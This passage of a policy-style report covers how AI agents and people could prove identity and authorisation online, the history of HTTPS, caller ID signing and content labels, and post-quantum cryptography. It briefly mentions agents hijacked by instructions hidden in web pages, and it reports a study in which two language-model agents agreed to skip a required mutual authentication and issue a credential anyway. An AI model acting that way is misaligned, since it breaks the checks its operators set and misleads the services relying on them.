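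*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, recommends much the same checks. It also advises services to set their own limits and to ask the person again before doing anything unusual or irreversible. These precautions matter because attackers can hijack an agent, for instance with instructions hidden in a web page. The hijacked agent couldn't spend $500 of Ines's money, but it could spend $200 on the wrong tent and send it to a stranger. Her permission could prevent the misdelivery by specifying her address. Preventing the wrong purchase is much harder, because the shop would have to know what Ines meant by "a good tent". Otsuka and colleagues count verifying intent among the problems that no current technology solves.

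### Who keeps the running total

Ines's total is easy to track because she chose one shop. If she let the agent spend $200 anywhere, the shops would need a shared total, or each might accept an order for the full amount. Card networks are well placed to track it because they already process the payments. They would also see every purchase, as they do now.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both build on Web Bot Auth, according to Rijo. Google has developed the Agent Payments Protocol for delegating purchases and showing that the buyer authorised them. With Mastercard, it has also developed Verifiable Intent, a compatible framework that lets users authorise and control what agents buy. Google and Mastercard have given both designs to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, which replace passwords with cryptographic keys. Its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar,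 says the alliance will develop ways for users to authorise agents and for services to check that authorisation. Members from Google and OpenAI are among the chairs of one of two groups, and members from Visa and Mastercard chair the other. The results may therefore be adopted quickly, but companies that sell agents and process payments will have a lot of influence over the rules.

Another approach tracks total spending on a blockchain, where the account itself can enforce a limit and accept a key that expires at a set time. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2 of 13 agent-specific standards for the Ethereum blockchain were final, though developers often use such standards before they are final.

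x402, a protocol for payments between machines, had handled more than 75 million transactions by December 2025, according to Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement*. Srinivasan argues that its wallet signatures identify the user who authorised an agent. That goes too far. A wallet signature shows that someone controls a key, and if the agent holds the key, the signature doesn't show that a person approved the purchase.

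Demand for this is still uncertain. Srinivasan quotes a Visa statement that 2025 would be the last year consumers shopped and paid alone. In August 2026, Loosemore wrote that agents were only beginning to make payments "at the margins".

### Two agents that agreed to skip a check

In the $200 example, ordinary software at the shop does the checking. In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when language models run the procedure instead. They gave agents credentials and tools for signing and verifying them, then told them in plain language to check each other before going further. They tested four OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families.

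In one of more than 800 runs, an agent failed to authenticate itself, and the two agents agreed that authenticating only one of them was enough. One then issued the other a new credential, although the instructions required both to prove who they were. We can't infer much from a single case with old models about how often newer agents would do this, but one wrongly issued credential can do lasting damage because other agents will accept it later.

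Ordinary failures were much more common. Agents forgot data they had received, waited for messages that never came, or misspelled part of a credential while passing it on, which made its signature invalid. GPT-4.1 completed nearly every run in two of the three procedures but did badly in the third, even though the instructions were almost the same. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues warn against concluding that language models can never manage such procedures, but they plan to move the exchange of credentials into conventional code. The model would still decide when to start a conversation and which credentials to share. That division seems right, since a program that always runs the check will run it whatever the other agent says.

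### Everyone who doesn't sign

Malicious agents won't sign their requests, or will use a new address whenever a site blocks the old one. Meunier and Major accept this and write that the protocol is for honest programs that want sites to recognise them. It can still stop a scraper from impersonating Google, because the scraper can't produce Google's signature, but only once Google signs all its requests.

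To reduce abuse more generally, a site would have to treat unsigned visitors worse, and nearly all human visitors are unsigned. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 visits in an hour, 600 from people, 100 from signed agents and 300 from unsigned bots. Signatures let the shop identify the 100 signed agents. It still has to separate people from bots in the other 900 visits with the same CAPTCHAs and hidden scores as before, because blocking them all would turn away 600 potential customers.

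Meunier and Major insist that a missing signature is no evidence that a visitor is a bot or has something to hide. A site under attack may still give unsigned visitors more challenges. This would most hurt people with unusual browsers or privacy tools, who already do badly on hidden scoring.

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a system that would let a site admit wanted agent traffic and limit its volume without tying a request to a particular sender. The working group set aside 40 minutes for the proposal in July 2026, as much as for the main one, according to the IETF's agenda.

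Services can also protect themselves without identifying anyone. Loosemore recommends spending caps, fresh confirmation, receipts and a way to undo mistakes, which work whether the user is a person or an agent. Chan and colleagues point out that, unlike agent IDs, tools for overseeing agents and reversing their actions are useful even if few others adopt them. For a shop or a tax office, though not for a petition, these measures may be a better place to start than an identity system.

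### Cloudflare's list

A small developer can easily publish a key, but getting sites to trust it is harder. Cloudflare has a category called "signed agents" for those that act mainly for individual users. According to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, an agent must comply with Cloudflare's policy and send signatures that Cloudflare can validate to qualify. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that operators must apply, meet traffic thresholds and risk removal if their traffic falls. The blog calls this quality control for Cloudflare's customers and gatekeeping for everyone else. A hobbyist's agent that makes fifty requests a day can sign every one and still not qualify.

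Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in identifying bots. It began using signatures to verify them on the same day it launched a service for charging AI crawlers, and a site has to identify a crawler to bill it.

The specification, which a Cloudflare engineer co-wrote, partly answers the objection. Anyone can publish a key, and any site can check it without Cloudflare or a prior relationship with the agent. The charter also tells the working group to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". On access more broadly, Cloudflare argues that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans", so sites should care about intent and behaviour.

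These answers are good on the protocol but weaker on how people will use it. Most small sites won't write their own rules for hundreds of agents, so a few network companies will decide, through their default settings, which agents get in. Broader industry support only partly solves this, because the new supporters are large companies too. *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026) reports that Google, Shopify and several browser makers backed another Cloudflare protocol for trust in agents in June 2026. Srinivasan warns that a handful of identity providers could become a "cartel". The proposed remedies are simpler registration and exemptions for small developers, along with scrutiny by competition authorities.

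### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with a built-in agent that can shop for its user. According to Srinivasan, Amazon's main complaint is that Comet identifies itself as an ordinary Chrome browser when its agent is at work. Amazon wants such agents to declare themselves. Perplexity responded publicly that an agent acting on a customer's instructions has the customer's permission and doesn't need to announce itself separately.

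Srinivasan thinks signatures could help courts settle such disputes. Under a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, liability under the main American computer crime law depends on whether someone got past a closed gate, not on whether they broke a site's written rules. A site that required a cryptographic credential would arguably have such a gate, and the records would show whether an agent presented a valid credential, forged one or went around the check.

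This works for pages meant only for agents. It works less well for a shop's ordinary pages, because the shop has to admit human customers, who have no such credential. An agent in a customer's own browser can access these pages the same way without forging anything. For this reason, Loosemore expects some agents to be indistinguishable from the customer.

The dispute is also about who controls the sale. A shop chooses which products and advertisements its visitors see first, and an agent can ignore those choices. If agents have to identify themselves, Amazon can exclude the ones that compete with its own shopping assistant, even when they do exactly what the customer asked. IETF meeting slides on reCAPTCHA and agents describe agents as "guilty by association" with abusive bots and argue that they will need special treatment to succeed. Until shops treat signed agents better than unsigned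 ones, an honest operator may be better off letting its agent pass as an ordinary Chrome browser.

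## Web encryption, caller ID and content labels: how long deployment takes

Web Bot Auth is less than two years old, so it can't show how long it takes before people rely on a system. Web encryption, caller ID authentication and content labels have longer records. All three add digital signatures to things people already used, namely websites, phone calls and pictures. They are a good test of the fourth premise of the case for building early, that replacements take years and need many parties.

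### Certificates for websites

HTTPS uses a certificate to show that a browser has reached the right site. The certificate states that a particular public key belongs to whoever controls a domain name, such as bank.example. It is signed by a certificate authority, and browsers come with a list of authorities they trust. Someone who diverts a visitor to a fake copy of bank.example can't present a valid certificate for that name. But a criminal who registers bank-login.example can get a valid certificate for it, and phishing sites now routinely have one.

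Browsers have supported HTTPS since about 1995, but for the next 20 years most sites used it only for logins and payments, if at all. A site's owner usually had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it. Google's *Transparency Report* notes that some organisations lacked technical resources or didn't see encryption as a priority. Google itself had trouble managing certificates for its blogging service, Blogger, because customers could use their own domain names.

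Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, removed both the price and most of the work.

1. The site's server creates a key pair and asks for a certificate for its domain.
2. Let's Encrypt replies with a random value.
3. The server publishes that value at an agreed address on the site.
4. Let's Encrypt fetches it, which confirms that whoever asked controls the domain.
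5. Let's Encrypt signs a certificate that lasts 90 days. The server repeats the procedure before it expires, without anyone having to remember.

Google meanwhile put pressure on unencrypted sites to switch. In 2014 it began to favour HTTPS sites slightly in its search results. In January 2017 its Chrome browser began to mark unencrypted pages as "Not secure" if they collected passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the warning to all unencrypted pages.

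| Date | Chrome users on | Share of pages or traffic over HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Android | about 30% |
| November 2016 | Android | over 40% |
| November 2016 | Desktop | over 50% |
| 2017 | Android | 64% |

The Android figures come from VentureBeat and Neowin's *More Chrome traffic is encrypted than ever before*, and the desktop figure comes from Google (2016). The encrypted share is now well above 90%.

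Neowin and Threatpost both give free certificates much of the credit for the spread of HTTPS, which is plausible for small sites. But Neowin also reports that the number of the web's top 100 sites using HTTPS by default rose from 37 to 71 in a year, and those sites could always afford a certificate. Pressure from browsers and search engines probably mattered more to them.

Unlike most identity systems, HTTPS also already had support in nearly every visitor's browser, so a site could adopt it independently and protect its visitors the same day.

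### How a carrier signs a call

Caller ID has the same weakness the web had before HTTPS. The caller's equipment supplies the number that appears on the recipient's screen, and traditionally nobody checked it. Scammers exploit this by "spoofing", or displaying a number that belongs to a bank or a neighbour. To combat spoofing, the US uses a system called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the phone company signs the call on the caller's behalf. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of rules proposed by the US telecoms regulator, the FCC, describes how it works.

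1. The caller's carrier considers what it knows about the customer and their right to use the number, and picks an attestation level, A, B or C.
2. It puts the number and the level in a short record and signs the record with its private key.
3. It attaches the record to the message that sets up the call, along with the address of its public key.
4. Any carriers in between pass the message on.
5. The recipient's carrier fetches the key and checks the signature. It can use the result, together with other data, to decide whether to block the call or label it as likely spam.

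A governing body set up by the industry decides which carriers may sign, and 11 approved authorities issue their certificates.

| Level | What the carrier vouches for | Share of calls received, August 2026 | Robocalls among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified their link to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer but not whether they may use the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
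| C | Neither, for instance because the call came from abroad | 8.0% | 7.8% |

The percentages come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells software for signing calls and filtering robocalls, and its figures cover calls received by the carriers that use that software.

A C-level call is about five times as likely to be a robocall as an A-level call, but the levels are still a poor basis for blocking. Out of 1,000 calls, about 338 arrive with an A, and about five of those are robocalls. Another 80 arrive with a C, and about six of those are robocalls. A carrier that trusted every A-level call would let through nearly two-fifths of the robocalls that carry any level. Blocking every C-level call would stop six robocalls but also block 74 other calls.

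### Eight years to reach half of calls

STI-GA (2026), which governs the signing framework, says the industry created both the framework and STI-GA in 2018. Congress made signing mandatory in 2019, and carriers had until 30 June 2021 to introduce it on their internet-based networks. The law allowed extensions for carriers that would suffer undue hardship or relied on older equipment, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). The FCC later applied the requirement to carriers that bring in calls from abroad and to some that only pass calls along.

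In August 2026, more than five years after the deadline, 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature. TransNexus describes this as the highest share it has seen but "far from the level needed". Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 5.5 points in July alone, to 54.3%, so the share was still below half in June. Some of that rise may come from a single large carrier, or from a change in which carriers use the company's software, rather than from a change across the whole phone system.

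Many caller ID signatures are lost on the way because they travel in a type of message that only internet-based phone networks use. If any part of the route runs over older equipment, the signature disappears, even when both ends support signing. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, TransNexus suspects that some carriers deliberately send calls through old equipment to "launder" their identity.

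TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted NPRM Proposing Measures to Close the Non-IP Caller ID* (2025) describes a plan to close this gap, which the FCC proposed in April 2025, almost four years after the original deadline. Carriers would have two years to replace their old equipment or adopt one of the newer methods for authenticating calls on it.

### What signing did to robocalls

Americans received just over 4.25 billion robocalls in June 2026, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026). YouMail, which sells robocall protection, counted about 50 billion in 2021, or roughly 4.2 billion a month, so the monthly total has hardly changed since the deadline. The total includes lawful calls such as appointment reminders, and nobody knows how many robocalls there would have been without signing. But if signing had a large effect on the total, other changes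 must have cancelled it out. Speakers on a July 2026 panel, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *How to Fight Back Against Fraudulent Robocalls* (2026), warned that anti-fraud tools can't keep up with scammers who use AI and cheap internet calling.

Part of the explanation is that an A doesn't certify the purpose of the call, so a scammer who rents a real number is entitled to one. Carriers also give A's that callers haven't earned. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. In the best-known case, the carrier Lingo Telecom gave A's to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that played an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. According to the FCC, Lingo had relied on its customer's general assurance that it would use only numbers it was entitled to.

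A false signature can still be useful because it identifies the carrier that made it. One company that traces robocalls told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. Regulators can cut such carriers off. In September the FCC gave American networks two days to begin blocking all traffic from 14 of them (FCC, 2026). However, the owners of a blocked carrier can register again under a new company. This is close to a Sybil attack on the register of phone companies, which has more than 11,000 entries. The FCC now proposes that carriers collect the names and identity documents of the owners of any carrier whose calls they accept.

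### Signed records inside pictures

Content Credentials are signed records of how a picture, video or sound recording was made. C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies formed in 2021, maintains the standard.

1. An image generator or camera finishes a picture and computes a hash of its contents.
2. It writes a record with the hash, the name of the tool and a statement of how the picture came about, for example that AI generated it.
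3. It signs the record and stores it inside the picture file.
4. If somebody edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the old one.
5. A platform that receives the file can recompute the hash, check the signatures and show users a label.

If someone changes the picture without updating the record, the hash no longer matches. But anyone can delete the record, and a screenshot doesn't copy it. A picture without a record may be a genuine photograph, an AI image from a tool that doesn't support the standard, or an AI image that has lost its record. The basic standard focuses on the file's history. The press standards body IPTC describes an additional specification that lets creators and publishers claim content as theirs.

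Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested how platforms handle such files. In October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only what people had made with its in-app tool.

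Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Indicator found that every platform except Instagram had improved and that Google had become more consistent about attaching the records.

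The failures occurred at different points. Meta sits on the C2PA steering committee but did not seem to attach Content Credentials to output from its AI site. According to IPTC (2026), Meta used a different marking, which Instagram recognised on some images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognise. By contrast, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop the standard, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally.

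Most large platforms also remove the record when they compress an uploaded picture, even if they have used the record to apply a label. If someone downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere, the new post has no record of the picture's history. According to the marketing site Make Influence, the think tank RAND said in a June 2026 analysis that it was unrealistic to expect every company involved, from the picture's capture to its display, to preserve the record.

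These tests were easy because the auditor used well-known tools and didn't try to hide anything. Someone producing a deceptive fake can choose a tool that attaches no record. Someone who wants a fake to look authentic can display it on a screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its pictures. The signature would correctly show that the camera took the picture.

### Who moves first and who pays

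All three systems faced the same problem at the start. A credential is of little use until many people have it and many services accept it.

Suppose a website has a million visitors a year, and accepting a new credential would cost it $50,000 a year. Each visitor who uses the credential saves the site 10 cents in fraud and moderation. If 2% of visitors have it, the site saves $2,000 and loses $48,000 overall. The site breaks even only if half its visitors have the credential. If most sites make this calculation and decline to accept it, few people will enrol, and the share will stay at 2%. If the share rose above half, accepting the credential could be profitable for all of these sites.

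HTTPS avoided most of this problem because the browsers were already in place. Web Bot Auth has a similar advantage, since Cloudflare can check signatures for millions of sites at once. For caller ID, Congress required carriers to sign calls, and the European wallet will rely on a legal duty to accept it. Content labels depended mainly on voluntary promises until regulation began to catch up in 2026. Adobe started attaching records automatically across its products that August, and its *Generative AI content transparency* cites new regulations as the reason. This sequence suggests that voluntary adoption reaches the break-even point slowly, though content labels are also the youngest of the three systems.

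Another difficulty is that the companies that pay may not be the ones that benefit. A carrier that checks its customers carefully mostly protects other carriers' customers from scam calls, and it may lose money because it earns more when it carries more calls. Numeracle, which sells caller identity services, told the FCC that this conflict of interest makes originating carriers the wrong parties to vet callers. Law360's *Rural Telecom Providers Worried Over IP Transition Costs* reports that small carriers support replacing old equipment but don't want to bear a disproportionate share of the cost while larger carriers get the benefits.

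The number of parties that have to cooperate each time also matters a lot. If a call passes through *k* networks and each preserves the signature with probability *p*, the signature arrives with probability *p*^*k*. With four networks that each preserve it 86% of the time, only 55% of calls arrive signed, which happens to be about the share TransNexus measured. Real networks vary much more than this, but the example shows that a system can work only half the time even when most participants do their job. In TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, a summary of what companies and others told the FCC, eight commenters blamed old equipment along the route and five blamed undeserved A's.

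Only the browser and the site take part in an HTTPS connection while it is in use, and a network between them can't remove the encryption unnoticed. Personhood credentials are similar, because once an issuer has enrolled a person, that person's phone deals directly with the service. Delegation through a chain of agents is more like a phone call, because each agent has to pass on the permission correctly.

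### T minus L

If pressure on existing checks will peak in year *T* and a replacement takes *L* years to deploy, work has to start by year *T* − *L*. Web encryption, caller ID and content labels give some idea of *L*.

| System | Start | Point reached | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS, first browsers | about 1995 | Half of desktop page loads, November 2016 | about 21 |
| HTTPS on Android, after the push began | April 2015, at 30% | 64% of traffic, 2017 | 2–3 |
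| Caller ID signing | 2018 | 54.8% of calls, August 2026 | about 8 |
| Content labels | 2021 | 67% of test files on the best platforms, March 2026 | about 5 |

If the peak comes in 2030, a system that takes as long to deploy as caller ID signing would have had to begin in 2022. If it begins in January 2027, it would reach the same level of deployment in 2035. A system that spreads as fast as HTTPS did on Android could begin in 2027 and be ready in time, but only if somebody had spent the previous two decades putting compatible software on nearly every device.

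These figures probably understate *L*. They measure the time to reach about half of full adoption, which is often not enough. A phone user can't treat an unsigned call as suspicious while 45% of calls are unsigned. The table also includes only systems that gained some adoption. It omits Google's plan to let websites check visitors' devices, which has no lead time to measure because Google abandoned it in 2023.

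However, the deployment time *L* isn't fixed. HTTPS spread slowly while few sites had a reason to use it, then quickly once certificates were free and browsers warned users about unencrypted sites. Because pressure shortens deployment, a project that starts a year earlier, when there is little pressure, can't expect to finish a full year earlier.

*T* is even harder to estimate. AI agents already pass many CAPTCHAs, but the record of covert accounts and fraud doesn't show when impersonation will become overwhelming. If *T* is only two or three years away, a new system would probably come too late even if work started immediately, and services would do better to rely on measures they can take alone, such as spending limits and fresh confirmation. The calculation most strongly supports starting now if *T* falls roughly between 2030 and 2035.

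### The case for waiting

Delay has advantages as well as drawbacks. A standard written before anyone has much experience with a problem can lock in the wrong design. Caller ID signing provides two examples. Its designers built it only for internet-based networks, and eight years later the industry was still arguing about older networks. The standard also let each carrier decide what counts as a customer's legitimate right to a number. In 2026, the FCC concluded that some carriers were interpreting that right too broadly and proposed stricter rules.

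Regulation can make such choices harder to change. The first carriers required to comply only have to follow the versions of the standards in force on 31 March 2020. The FCC is now asking whether to require the current versions instead.

HTTPS shows that starting early need not lead to this result. Its first versions had serious security flaws, but a browser and a site agree on which version to use at the start of each connection, so engineers could introduce better versions alongside the old ones and later switch the old ones off. A system that has stored a billion people's iris codes or built one identity number into every form is much harder to replace.

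Visible harm also persuades people to adopt protections they have ignored for years. In 2010, a free browser add-on called Firesheep let anyone in a café take over the Facebook accounts of other people on the same unencrypted wireless network. Facebook began offering full HTTPS a few months later, although specialists had long known about the risk. Congress acted on caller ID after years of complaints about robocalls. Someone who tries to deploy a personhood credential before most services feel any harm may spend a lot of money and reach only 2% of visitors.

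Neither point justifies doing nothing until the pressure arrives. Visible harm creates an incentive to adopt something, but it doesn't ensure that a good option exists. Institutions in a hurry choose from whatever is available, which for British age checks included uploaded identity documents, and they also lock in the designs they choose.

The most useful distinction is between designing a system and getting everyone to use it. If a credential needs four years of design and testing and another four to spread, finishing the design before the first serious harm cuts the time from that harm to broad use from eight years to four. Early design also costs much less than a mandate and leaves room to change course. HTTPS benefited from such preparation, though largely by accident.

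Designers can't find every problem on paper, and the problem of undeserved A's only became clear once many carriers were signing real calls. Early versions therefore need real users, preferably in places where somebody already loses money to fake participants. Online survey companies are good candidates because they pay for each respondent and bots take some of those payments. A company could also try a credential with its own panel without waiting for the rest of the internet.

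## December 2026: AI finds weaknesses in the cryptography itself

Every signature and credential described so far is secure only if certain calculations are infeasible. The 2024 proposal for personhood credentials assumed that AI would not change this. In the first week of December 2026, the US government and two AI companies disclosed that work with unreleased AI models had exposed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet.

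### Three statements in four days

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and two other federal bodies said that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA also urged the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Post-quantum cryptography uses different mathematics from the older public-key methods, which a large enough quantum computer could break.

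The move to quantum-resistant encryption was already under way. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier in the year had brought the deadline for federal agencies forward from 2035 to 2030. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods.

Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the guidance the same day. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) is two sentences long and has no technical content. The companies that had made the discoveries explained a little more on 5 December in a joint statement with OpenAI that Anthropic (2026) published.

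| Question | What the two companies disclosed |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| What is weak? | The mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet |
| Which algorithms? | Withheld |
| What would an attack require? | Withheld, including whether it needs a quantum computer |
| How and exactly when did they find them? | Withheld, beyond "in recent months" |
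| Are the US post-quantum standards affected? | No |
| Is the public in danger? | Not immediately |

Both companies will finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. According to a report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), British officials have confirmed that an undisclosed discovery exists. Several outsiders have published guesses about which algorithms are affected, but neither company has confirmed any.

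The assurance that there is no immediate danger could mean that an attack would take an enormous amount of computing, or only that nobody hostile is known to have found one. These possibilities would leave very different amounts of time to replace the older methods.

### The lattice papers are a separate matter

On 30 November, two days before the government's announcement, Anthropic published AI-assisted papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of several post-quantum standards. News reports often covered the papers and the announcement together, but Anthropic and OpenAI say the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to the papers.

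A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given position is easy in two dimensions but seems infeasible in hundreds. Two American standards rely on problems like this. Computers use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key and ML-DSA to make digital signatures. Both standards use "structured" lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern keeps keys short and calculations fast.

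Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. The number of steps it needs grows roughly like *n*^(*c* × log *n*), where *n* measures the size of each structured component and *c* is a constant. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 makes the step count only about 27% longer in digits, because its number of digits grows with the square of log *n* (9² ÷ 8² ≈ 1.27). If the step count grew exponentially, its number of digits would double.

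However, at the sizes people use, the new attack is much less efficient than older ones. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The standards also get stronger by adding more components while keeping *n* at 256, so the result doesn't directly apply to how they scale. Anthropic found no improved attack on unstructured lattices, and the group sees other results in the papers as evidence that unstructured lattices are secure.

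The group still expects someone to improve the attack soon. It recommends continuing the move, choosing the highest security level an application can support, and standardising more methods with different mathematical foundations. Otto reports that Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, advised people already using these standards to do nothing for now, because a hasty change could introduce a worse mistake.

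NIST (2026), the US standards institute, said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also told organisations to speed up the move to them. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the statement of confidence appears to cover only the published research, not the private disclosures.

### Forging a credential and unmasking its holder

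Nearly every system in the earlier sections uses one of two older kinds of mathematics. RSA, the method in the blind-signature example with *n* = 55, fails if someone can factor large numbers. Elliptic-curve methods fail if someone can reverse a repeated operation, much like recovering the secret exponent from a toy pseudonym in the 2024 proposal. The December discoveries do not necessarily affect every system listed in the table below.

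A break could let an attacker forge new credentials, unmask the people who used genuine ones, or both. Forgery is possible in every row, so the last column covers only unmasking.

| System | Method | Would a break expose past users? |
|---|---|---|
| Website certificates | RSA or elliptic curves | Not through the certificate, though recorded traffic may be at risk |
| Web Bot Auth | Usually Ed25519, an elliptic-curve signature | No, the signature hides nothing |
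| Caller ID signing | Elliptic-curve signatures | No, the signature hides nothing |
| Content Credentials | RSA or elliptic-curve signatures | No, the signature hides nothing |
| Passport chips | RSA or elliptic-curve signatures | No, the signature hides nothing |
| Idena | Elliptic-curve signatures | No, the ledger is already public |
| Apple's Private Access Tokens | RSA blind signatures | No, the blinding doesn't depend on a hard calculation |
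| European wallet and age app | Elliptic-curve signatures, with hashes hiding undisclosed facts | No, the hashes don't use the older mathematics |
| World ID | Elliptic-curve zero-knowledge proofs | Not through the proofs, but possibly through the nullifiers if an attacker could compute the network's second secret |

An issuer can recover from forgery by replacing its key and cancelling everything it signed with the old one, but unmasking a user is permanent, and an attacker can prepare for it by keeping old records. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Anonymous accounts face the same risk, and it is more serious for World's split iris codes. No amount of computing can break the splitting, but the pieces have to be sent to different operators. Someone who recorded all of them in transit could rebuild the code if they later broke the encryption,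 and people can't change their irises.

The personhood credential sketched in the 2024 proposal has this kind of weakness. Its issuer keeps a public list of keys, each computed from a user's secret. Suppose each key is the remainder when 2 raised to the power of the secret is divided by 47, as before. Alice's secret is 7, so her key on the list is 34. Someone who could recover the 7 from the 34 could then compute her pseudonyms at the forum and the review site, 28 and 14. Scrambling the pseudonyms with a hash function wouldn't help, because the attacker would have the secret and could compute the hash too. The list has to hide the secrets without relying on the older mathematics, for instance by containing hashes instead of keys.

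### Signatures 38 times as long

The first drawback of replacing Ed25519 with ML-DSA is larger signatures. An Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes, while one made with ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of ML-DSA, is 2,420 bytes.

| Method | Mathematics | Public key, bytes | Signature, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | Elliptic curves | 32 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-44 | Structured lattices | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-87 | Structured lattices | 2,592 | 4,627 |
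| SLH-DSA, smallest version | Hash functions | 32 | 7,856 |

The larger signatures would be a nuisance for Web Bot Auth. A site that receives a million signed requests would receive about 2.4 gigabytes of signatures, compared with 64 megabytes using Ed25519. The increase would hardly matter for a European age app that stores 30 single-use copies of a credential on a phone, because their keys and signatures would take up roughly 112 kilobytes instead of 3.

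Caller ID has a bigger problem because many phone networks send the call setup message in a single packet, and the standard generally requires a different transport method for messages over about 1,300 bytes. An ML-DSA-44 signature alone exceeds that limit, so some carriers would have to change equipment as well as software.

### No standard for post-quantum anonymous credentials

NIST has standardised post-quantum signatures such as ML-DSA, but no standards body has yet standardised a post-quantum anonymous credential. A designer can't simply put ML-DSA into Apple's scheme, because ML-DSA has no equivalent of RSA's removable blinding factor.

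The usual workaround is to keep the signature secret and send a zero-knowledge proof that it exists. In *Post-Quantum Privacy Pass via Post-Quantum Anonymous Credentials* (2023), Policharla, Westerbaan and colleagues built anonymous tokens this way from a modified version of ML-DSA's predecessor. Each token was 85–175 kilobytes and took 0.3–5 seconds to generate. An ordinary RSA signature used in blind tokens is 256 bytes. People might accept a wait of a few seconds once, when opening an account, but a check that slow would be a poor replacement for one they don't notice.

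*Everlasting Anonymous Rate-Limited Tokens* (Chairattana-Apirom, Döttling and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise in which tokens stay unlinkable even if an attacker has unlimited computing power, but protection against forgery still rests on elliptic curves. The paper's reason is that a fully post-quantum version would be rather inefficient. Prioritizing unlinkability seems sensible, since unmasking is permanent.

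Google's 2024 method for proving facts from government credentials takes a similar approach. The proof relies on hash functions, so the holder's privacy doesn't depend on elliptic curves. The government's signature on the credential still does, so someone who could forge it could produce a valid proof about a person who doesn't exist.

### Two readings of the news

Advocates of building early can cite December's events as support. AI found weaknesses in systems that almost everyone trusted, and replacing those systems will take years. Passports, certificates and wallets need new signatures anyway, so this is a convenient time to add the missing proofs of personhood and delegation. It's also easier to change keys while a new system is small, as World ID is with 17 million holders, than after a billion people have joined.

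The opposite reading is that systems deployed now may rely on methods that will soon have to be replaced. A system started now that spread as slowly as caller ID signing would be only half deployed five years after American agencies are due to have abandoned the older mathematics. If it used that mathematics throughout, its operators would have to replace it before most people had it. Each year of use would also add records that an attacker might later unmask.

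Each reading is right for some systems. Web Bot Auth can spread now, because its signatures hide nothing and an operator can publish a new key within a day. Blind-signed tokens can also go ahead for uses that can tolerate a period of forgery, such as keeping bots out of a shop. A personhood credential whose anonymity depends on elliptic curves shouldn't be given to millions of people until its designers have fixed the parts that could expose past users.

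### Designing for replacement

Otto quotes Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, which sells tools for managing keys and certificates, on the need for "crypto-agility". An organisation has this if it knows where it uses cryptography and can replace it without disrupting everything else. For a credential, the replacement could work as follows.

1. Each credential states which method the issuer used to sign it.
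2. The issuer adds a new key and signs each new credential with both the old method and the new one.
3. Services update their software to check both signatures and reject a credential if either fails.
4. Credentials with only the old signature expire.
5. Services stop accepting the old method on its own.

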